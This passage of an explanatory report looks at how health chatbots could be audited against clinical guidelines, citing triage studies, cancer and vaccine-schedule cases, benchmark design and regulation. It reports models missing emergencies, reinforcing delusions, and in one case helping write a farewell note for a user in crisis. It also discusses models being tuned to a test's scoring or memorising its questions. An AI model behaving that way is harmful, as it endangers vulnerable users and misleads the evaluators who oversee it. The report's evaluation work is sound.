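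ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). All 64 responses came from four cases covering only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the response described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but also mentioned that he could still speak in full sentences and recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

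Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the error rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage is the rate for emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

The main published criticism is of the test's format. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of the four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four emergency cases to six other models in four formats (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). The table shows the share of responses scored as under-triage.

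| Wording of the case | Model chooses a letter | Model answers in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

In the patient-style cases answered in free text, the AI told the patient to see someone the same day in every response scored as under-triage. In many, it also said to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale has no level between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("now"), so the LLM judges scored same-day advice as C. A physician who audited a sample of the answers considered most of them safe and disagreed that the asthma cases required a D.

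This criticism makes the 51.6% a poor estimate of ChatGPT Health's error rate, but it does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, used only one of the 16 versions of each case, and relied on one physician to question a standard set by three physicians. With the original prompt, their six models recommended the emergency department for every patient with diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health did not in 5 of the 16 responses to the version of this case with laboratory results.

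Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of their article, that natural conversation "rescues" triage. Across all 60 cases, patient-style questions with free-text answers scored slightly lower than the original prompt (78.7% vs. 81.8%). The team argues that researchers should let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers before scoring its advice, because a single reply cannot show what a chatbot would recommend after a patient had checked their blood sugar.

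Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people use such products for triage regardless of the disclaimer. Their cases therefore tested a use that OpenAI should expect, even if the company does not recommend it.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%). Users cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to identify these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots stated high confidence in their answers every time.

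A triage score can also miss a failure. One of Ramaswamy's cases was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. In all 32 responses, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one of two levels of urgency the physicians had accepted as reasonable. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the version without test results, but in none of the 16 responses to the version that added normal blood tests. Blood tests have no bearing on whether someone thinking of suicide needs a crisis line, yet all 32 responses would get full marks for urgency.

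### Why experts depart from guidelines

The physicians in the triage study used guidelines as evidence for their own judgement. There are good reasons not to treat the guideline alone as the correct answer. Many recommendations rest on weak evidence, and advice that departs from a conditional recommendation may suit the person asking. Guidelines for different diseases can also conflict when one patient has both, as in the nutrition cases.

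Guidelines also go out of date. The German guideline on bowel cancer from January 2019 had no major revision until September 2025, in the middle of the period that Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) studied in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*. They scored each patient's treatment against the version in force on the day doctors chose the treatment, so the same advice could count as right for one patient and wrong for another a month later.

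Krollmann and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's treatment. They selected 30 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer at a German hospital. They gave GPT-5.4 the guidelines, asked it three times what further treatment each patient should have, and used the majority answer. An experienced surgical oncologist had worked out what the guidelines recommended.

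ChatGPT and the tumour board each fully matched the German guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases. Both fully matched in 17 cases, so ChatGPT alone did in 4, the board alone in 4, and neither in 5.

| | Board matched the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT matched the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| ChatGPT departed from it | 4 | 5 |

ChatGPT and the board would be equally good if the guideline were the only standard, but ChatGPT would lose marks against the board's decisions in the four cases where it followed the guideline and the board did not.

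The board may have had good reasons for its nine departures. Krollmann and colleagues mention a patient's other illnesses, individual risks and whether a treatment is feasible. Some of these reasons never appear in the written record, so ChatGPT could not have considered them. Of the 14 single answers in which ChatGPT departed from the main treatment, 6 concerned cases where the guideline allowed either further treatment or monitoring, so these answers may not have contradicted the guideline.

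Krollmann and colleagues conclude from the overlap that departures from the guideline often reflect difficult cases, not a failure of the model. The evidence for this is thin. If ChatGPT and the board had departed independently, both would match the guideline in about 15 cases and both would depart from it in about 3, on average. The actual numbers were 17 and 5, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a group of 30. ChatGPT's results did vary with cancer stage. It matched the guideline in all ten stage I cases but in neither of the two stage IV cases.

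A tumour board can also be wrong, and the study did not follow the patients to find out which departures from the guidelines helped them. Its results show that even a group of specialists can reach only 70% concordance, but they do not show that the remaining 30% was good care.

### What a public standard makes possible

A supporter of guideline audits can accept these objections and still prefer a published standard, because anyone can look up the recommendation, see where an answer departs from it and ask why. Krollmann and colleagues could identify the board's nine departures only because they had a guideline to compare its decisions with. If they had used the board's decisions as the standard, those departures would have counted as correct without anyone examining them.

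In the dispute about ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues had published their cases, correct answers and guideline citations, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues could rerun the cases and question whether the asthma patients needed emergency care. If the original study had reported only that experts considered half of the answers dangerous, outsiders could not have checked whether the experts were too strict.

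The standard behind a harm rating is harder to examine than a guideline. A reader may know that three physicians rated an option 9 without knowing why. NOHARM also keeps 70% of its cases private, which stops AI companies from training models on the answers but prevents outsiders from disputing those ratings. Outsiders can dispute public guidelines, but models can learn the expected answers from them.

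Openness helps only if scorers investigate departures from the guideline. They can accept more than one answer where the guideline does, as Ramaswamy's physicians did in half of their cases. They can also put departures with a valid stated reason in a separate category. If ChatGPT advised against chemotherapy because a patient was too frail, a clinician could check the patient's condition. An unexplained departure would still count as an error until someone justified it.

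### When the issuing bodies disagree

A public standard is less useful for judging advice when official bodies publish different ones. In the United States, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, both recommend vaccines for children, but in 2026 they were on opposite sides of a lawsuit about the federal schedule.

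Early in the year, the CDC announced changes that would cut the number of recommended childhood immunizations from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. The Academy and others sued. In March, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the changes, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026).

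The dispute continued after the injunction. In August, President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. CBS News reports that the order directs the CDC to align with an assessment calling for fewer vaccines. In September, a federal judge in California let a group of states continue a separate challenge to the cuts (Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*). An auditor who uses "the CDC schedule" as a standard therefore has to record the exact document and the date, and check whether a court had suspended it.

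The effect on a model's score can be large. Suppose a parent asks which immunizations are routinely recommended for all children. One model lists all 17 from the longer schedule, and another lists only the 11 from the shorter one. The table gives coverage and F1 for both, assuming that the longer list includes all 11. F1, the score from the test on British guidelines, also penalises additions.

| Answer | Coverage, 17-item schedule | F1, 17-item schedule | Coverage, 11-item schedule | F1, 11-item schedule |
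|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 17 immunizations | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.79 |
| Lists 11 immunizations | 65% | 0.79 | 100% | 1.00 |

The two models' F1 ranking reverses when the schedule changes, even though their advice stays the same. The longer answer gets perfect coverage under both schedules because additions don't lower the coverage score. A researcher who used coverage alone could therefore overlook the disagreement.

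Reporting results under each body's schedule would at least reveal such differences. Takizawa and colleagues likewise compared the Reddit advice with two sets of guidance. But advice that agrees with only one of two bodies should not automatically earn half marks, because one body may have better reasons than the other. An auditor can compare how each body reviewed the evidence, whether independent experts voted and whether the public could comment. The USPSTF's process includes all three steps. Ideally, the auditor would choose between the schedules on these grounds before seeing any model's score.

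A chatbot could explain that the bodies disagree, name the vaccines in dispute and give each side's reasons. Parents whose paediatrician and government give different advice most need this explanation, but a checklist taken from either schedule would give it no credit.

### Which errors each method finds

Experts who rate harm would also have to decide whether leaving out a disputed vaccine is dangerous. But they can give a harmless departure from a schedule a low harm rating, which a simple checklist cannot do. The next table compares how three methods handle particular errors.

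| What the answer does | Guideline checklist | Experts rating harm | Questions designed to draw out bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a recommended action | Finds it, but often gives it the same weight as any other omission | Find it and rate how serious it is | Find it only if a question covers that action |
| Recommends something dangerous that no guideline mentions | Misses it | Can find it, unless they rate only listed options | Find it if the researchers thought of the danger |
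| Repeats a guideline that is wrong or out of date | Counts it as correct | Find it if they know of better evidence | Find it only if the raters do not rely on the same guideline |
| Departs from a guideline for a good reason | Counts it as an error | Can accept it | Can show this if the raters consider the reason |
| Gives harmful advice only when the user pushes for it | Misses it with neutral questions | Miss it with neutral questions | Find it |

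The man who replaced salt with bromide illustrates the second row. Even NOHARM's judge would not have penalised a suggestion to eat bromide unless bromide had been among the listed options.

All three methods evaluate only the text of an answer, so they cannot detect the loss of information that Bean and colleagues found between a chatbot's answer and the user's decision.

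## How audits could become routine

Most studies so far have measured a chatbot only once. Johnson and Gaissmaier, who repeated their test after a year, are a rare exception. Hospitals use audit as one step in a cycle. They measure care against a standard, report the results to the staff who provided it, change something and measure again.

### What audit achieves with clinicians

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews 292 randomised trials of the practice. The trials most often measured how doctors prescribed drugs or ordered tests, then showed them the results, usually with training or other support. The share of care that met the standard rose by 6.2 percentage points on average (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors delivered 54.9% of recommended care, as in McGlynn's audit, the same gain would bring them to about 61%.

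The typical improvement is smaller than the mean. Half of the 558 outcomes improved by 2.7 points or less, and a quarter did not improve at all. Unlike the median, the mean reflects the size of the few large gains, and it also gives bigger trials more weight. Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate, and the trials it analysed date from June 2020 or earlier.

Gains were larger where performance was initially poor. They were also larger when clinicians received their own figures instead of their team's, saw how their best-performing peers did, and got a plan for improving. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, which the reviewers had not expected. These findings mostly come from comparing different trials, so this may only mean that people repeat feedback when a problem is stubborn.

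Much of this also applies to a company that develops a language model. Where a doctor would see their own figures, the company would see a score for one model version in one product. It can compare that score with the best competitor's on the same questions, as doctors are compared with a top peer. Instead of an action plan, the auditor can provide the failed answers, each with the recommendation and a clinician's note on what went wrong. The priorities would come from the weakest results, such as those on questions where the evidence is insufficient. It also helped when a respected colleague gave doctors the feedback in person, but this has no obvious equivalent for a company.

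The 6.2 points do not carry over to AI models, because every trial concerned health professionals. A developer can change the advice for all users at once, whereas a hospital has to change the habits of many people. The developers of the paediatric assistant in Chongqing, for example, seem to have removed many of its faults after a single audit. But a correction to the advice on fever may also alter the advice on rashes, so the second measurement has to cover all the questions, including those the model got right the first time.

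### A design that could be repeated

A routine audit starts with a bank of recommendations. Each entry needs the exact wording, the issuing body, the date, the population, the strength and any conditions. It also needs a checklist, a list of dangerous statements, and a note of any other body that disagrees. With 600 entries, the auditor could cover preventive care, nutrition, paediatrics and mental health in some depth. The auditor would publish the test questions for half the entries and keep the rest hidden.

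Each model would answer every question four times, in separate conversations. If a model gets 80% right, one answer to each of the 600 questions gives a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points, and the 300 hidden questions alone give a margin of about 4.5. Four answers per question narrow both margins somewhat and show how often the advice changes. A smaller set of cases would use simulated patients to test whether the model asks for missing facts.

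Several LLM judges from different developers would score the answers, and clinicians would check a sample, half of it drawn from answers the judges passed.

Auditors should report separate rates for omission, contradiction and excess (tests, drugs or warnings that the guideline does not support), because a single total would hide important differences between models. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations about many areas of life. The models differed by 15.9 points in how often they did something desirable, but by 38.6 points in how often they avoided something undesirable.

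Finally, clinicians would read a random sample of real conversations.

### The work in one round

Asking five products 600 questions each, and collecting four answers to every question, would produce 12,000 answers. Running 100 simulated cases twice on each product would add 1,000 conversations. The table shows the clinicians' estimated share of the work. The times are assumptions that a pilot could replace with measurements.

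| Task | Assumption | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Update a tenth of the bank | 60 entries, two clinicians, 30 minutes each | 60 |
| Check the judges on single answers | 600 answers, two clinicians, 3 minutes each | 60 |
| Settle disagreements | 90 answers, 5 minutes each | 8 |
| Check the judges on simulated conversations | 100 conversations, two clinicians, 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Read real conversations | 200 per product, one clinician, 10 minutes each | 167 |
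| Read a fifth of them a second time | 200 conversations, 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Total | | 361 |

In 361 hours, McGlynn's nurses could have read about 430 sets of patient records. Four rounds a year would occupy roughly one full-time clinician. Building the bank would take another 600 hours at the start, at the same rate of two clinicians spending 30 minutes each.

Reading real conversations takes more than half of the hours, so the total depends mainly on how long each one takes to read. At 20 minutes each, the total would rise to about 561 hours. Even 200 conversations per product is a small sample for finding rare dangers. If the clinicians found no dangerous advice in those 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%.

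When a developer releases a new model between rounds, the auditor could run only the question bank. This would produce 2,400 answers, and clinicians could check 120 of them in about 12 hours.

Computing costs are modest in comparison. *InclusionMed* (2026), an audit of medical AI tests and a ranking of 22 models, estimates the cost of each run from published prices. 12,000 answers would cost about $49,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's average of $4.12 a run, and under $800 at GPT-5.6 Luna's $0.064. Those averages include long tasks with software tools, so a single answer to a health question should cost less. The judges' fees would be extra.

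### Models and guidelines that change between rounds

Developers withdraw models, sometimes in the middle of a study. Common Sense Media (2026) was assessing a mental health app with more than 250,000 users when the app disappeared from Apple's App Store. Auditors can limit the damage by storing every answer, so that new judges or checklists can rescore it later. They can also include one or two open models in every round. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, so it will give the same sort of answers next year, and any shift in its score must come from the test.

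Models may also change while keeping the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they retested the same model name through the API two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Asking the same few dozen questions every week would help an auditor notice a change of this size.

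When guidelines are revised, auditors should score each answer against the version in force on the day of the question, as Krollmann and colleagues did for cancer treatment. This is fair to the model but makes audit rounds harder to compare, since a score can fall because a panel changed a recommendation. Auditors should therefore also report a score for the recommendations that stayed the same between rounds. A third score, for recommendations revised in the past year, would show how quickly each model's answers come to reflect the revisions.

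### Questions in the training data, and tuning to the score

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published tests. A model may then give the expected answer to a test question without being able to advise a patient whose case differs slightly. A model should learn the guideline itself, so the problem arises only when it has learned the test's particular questions and answers.

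Hidden questions are the best remedy, and comparing a model's scores on hidden and public questions measures the problem. Suppose a model scores 88% on 300 public questions and 80% on 300 hidden ones of similar difficulty. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With one answer per question, the auditor could not detect a gap much smaller than 6 points.

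A model may have already seen the material in a private test. *InclusionMed* adapted its private test of 312 diagnostic cases from case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model may have read the originals along with the diagnoses. Auditors should invent new patients for their hidden questions. They also need a written promise that the developer will not keep the questions, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's computers. Each year, auditors can publish some of the hidden questions so that outsiders can dispute the checklists, and write new questions to replace the published ones.

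Tuning to the score is harder to stop because a developer can do it without seeing the questions. The developer can make answers longer if the checklist rewards coverage, or add a referral to every reply if it rewards referrals. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a test described below, adjusts its scores for the length of the answer, which removes the reward for length. Reporting a separate rate for recommendations that the guideline does not support removes the reward for mentioning everything, because a model that does so will also make unsupported recommendations.

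A model can easily add a crisis line to its reply. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published an evaluation of how models respond to simulated users in a mental health crisis. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the evaluation found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support but also help write a farewell note, and a scorer who looked only for the referral would pass that reply.

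No scoring rule entirely removes the incentive to optimize a model for the test. The sample of real conversations is the best check, because a model that has improved only on the test will not do better in those conversations.

### The app and the API

Researchers usually test models through the API because software can send thousands of questions that way. Most people use an app, where the developer may add instructions, filters and banners. The app may also have more information about the user. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users in the United States can now connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different advice.

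Whether a model behaves better in its app or through the API varies by model. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half of them in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants copied every message by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, but the gap was smaller. The study used only 14 scenarios, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, but the gap for GPT-4o is too large to be explained by these limitations.

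Cantor and colleagues found that apps directly answered fewer dangerous questions about suicide than the API did. Transluce studied this difference with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It reports that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. An auditor therefore cannot test through the API and apply a standard correction to estimate how the apps behave.

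Auditors can address this by also putting a subset of the questions to each app. Entering 100 questions by hand into each of five apps would take 25 hours, at three minutes per question. If the two sets of scores differ, the auditor should report the app's score as the one that applies to the public. Developers could make this easier by giving auditors automated access to the same version of the product that consumers use.

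### Privacy

Health conversations are among the most private that people have with chatbots, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote one. Transluce avoided this problem by having OpenAI and Anthropic scan their own users' conversations and share only anonymised patterns. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic, then published them as a dataset. This protects users well, but the auditor has to trust the developer's summary and can't tell from the patterns whether a particular reply was safe.

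Auditors can read the replies themselves in two ways. Users can donate their conversations, but donors may differ from other users, just as the people who shared their medical records with McGlynn's team differed from those who didn't. Alternatively, clinicians can read a random sample inside the developer's secure system and take out only scores. The second option gives a better sample and is preferable if the auditor, not the developer, draws the sample. Users should know that clinicians may read their conversations, even if some then reveal less.

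### CHART, a standard for reports

An audit is useful to outsiders only if its report describes what the auditor did, and many reports on chatbots leave this out. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) set out the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) to correct this in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. Their earlier review of 137 studies found that fewer than 40% gave basic facts such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions.

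The team drew 120 possible checklist items from that review. It invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, researchers, journal editors and patients, to vote on the items in two rounds, and 531 took part in both. Voters could suggest further items and saw the first round's results before the second. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, then settled the list in more than 12 hours of online meetings. Researchers tried out the draft on ten published studies and asked only for small changes.

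The result has 12 items with 39 parts. Applied to the aneurysm question, they require a researcher to report:

- the name and version of the model, its release date, and whether the researcher used an app or an API;
- the exact question, who wrote it and whether patients helped;
- the day, city and country in which the researcher asked it, and whether each question had its own chat session;
- every answer in full;
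- the reference standard, who scored the answers, and whether the scorers knew which chatbot had written them;
- how the researcher chose the number of questions, and any test of whether answers stay the same;
- how answers departed from the standard, and which were potentially harmful, biased or misleading.

CHART covers how studies are reported, not how well chatbots perform, so a chatbot cannot pass or fail it. A study can follow every item and still be a poor test. It could ask five easy questions and give hedged answers full marks, as long as the report says so. Huo and colleagues make the same distinction and note that no tool yet exists for judging the quality of such studies. CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, and for these they recommend adding the older reporting standards.

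Even so, the requirement to publish every answer could help audits a great deal, because anyone who disagreed with a scoring rule could apply another one to the same answers. *InclusionMed* found enough material to rerun only 104 of the 388 medical AI tests it collected.

### HealthBench and the developers' own tests

OpenAI has published the best-known health tests by a developer, starting with HealthBench in 2025. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write the scoring criteria. The criteria are based on the physicians' judgement of each case, so a high score means agreement with them and not necessarily with a published recommendation. The survey also reports that scores dropped by a third when researchers looked at a model's worst performance instead of its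 average.

OpenAI published these scores for its own models. The "consensus" version uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

| Version of the test | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.0% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0% | 31.6% | 46.2% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 88.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% |

All three models now have successors, but the table still shows that the same model can look nearly faultless or quite unreliable depending on which row a reader sees. A developer that publishes its own results can choose which row to put first, though OpenAI published all three rows.

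HealthBench may now be too easy for its scores to separate the strongest models. *InclusionMed* tested eight models on it but left it out of its ranking because the scores did not distinguish them well enough. The ranking does include HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations about the questions clinicians bring to ChatGPT.

For *HealthBench Professional*, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) selected questions from 15,079 candidates, deliberately favouring ones that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models. They also had physicians answer every question, with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than the physicians and all other models tested. This selection should, if anything, have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, but the company also wrote the scoring rules and released the test together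 with the top-scoring product (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

Publishing the test has since allowed an outside team to use it. The ten models that rank highest in *InclusionMed* had a median score of 60.6 out of 100 on questions about pregnancy and women's health, but 49.9 in paediatrics and 49.4 in psychiatry. Psychiatry scores ranged from 23.0 to 70.2. Because the questions come from clinicians, the scores are weak evidence about advice to parents or patients, but they suggest that a routine audit should report paediatrics and psychiatry separately.

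In September 2026, OpenAI added a test for conversations with the public about mental health. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop it and that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. The company also uses its tests in announcements. In June it said that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its most advanced models on its own health evaluations, as Southern reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (2026). That would matter to far more people than a record score by a paid model, and an outside audit could easily check such a claim.

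### Independent evaluators

Transluce's evaluation comes closest to the routine audit described above, although it measures behaviour in crises rather than agreement with guidelines. It covered 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The team ran more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users, and automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

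For the older models, that result holds only for the API, because the apps no longer offered them. The team published its transcripts, the judges' scores and a template of its agreements with the three developers that gave it access.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, most of them at universities, run a public website that lets readers trace each model's scores back to the conversations. Experts agreed with the team's LLM judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed (kappa 0.667). The ranking of the models changed when the team weighted the parts of the test differently.

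Existing tests still serve patients poorly. The *InclusionMed* ranking uses five tests, and none focuses mainly on helping patients or the public. Of the 388 candidate tests, 88% included English and only 79 involved more than one exchange with the model.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, whether medical device law covers a product depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe. A general chatbot usually falls outside these rules if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health therefore has legal significance as well as warning users.

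Other rules apply to general chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to document their general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, depending on how they work, but it addresses illegal content and child protection, not whether medical advice is correct.

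American rules for chatbots come mostly from the states and deal mainly with crises. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an article on a health app's website, describes two state laws that require a protocol for users in crisis. An advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has discussed how well such products detect suicidal thoughts. Lawsuits may add to the pressure. OpenAI, Google and others face suits over suicides, and Florida has sued OpenAI, according to Axios.

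None of these rules requires a general chatbot to agree with clinical guidelines, or its developer to measure how often it does. A company could comply with all of them even if its chatbot told a kidney patient to eat the wrong amount of protein.

### Who should do the auditing

| Auditor | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including real conversations and unreleased models | Knows the model and can hire clinicians | Sells the product and decides what to publish |
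| Professional body | Only the public product | Writes or knows the guidelines | May defend its own recommendations and its members' work |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Experienced in judging evidence of safety | Open to political pressure |
| Independent laboratory | Whatever developers agree to | Experienced in testing models, but needs outside clinicians | Depends on developers' goodwill for access |

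Developers should test their own models, because only they can correct a fault before release. But their published scores aren't enough to establish whether the advice is good, because developers would be grading their own work. McGlynn's team did not ask doctors to grade their own charts for the same reason.

Professional bodies are the natural choice to write the checklists, but they aren't always neutral. In the dispute over the American vaccine schedule, for example, neither the American Academy of Pediatrics nor a government agency would be a neutral auditor. An auditor can depend less on any one body by taking its standards from several and naming the source of each.

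The best arrangement would probably divide the work. Professional bodies would maintain the bank and supply the clinicians. An independent laboratory would keep the hidden questions, run the tests and publish the results without needing the developer's approval. The regulator would guarantee access to the consumer product and to a random sample of conversations. Transluce obtained much of its access by agreement. But without guaranteed access, a developer that expects a bad result can refuse, so the products that most need an audit may be the ones nobody can examine properly.
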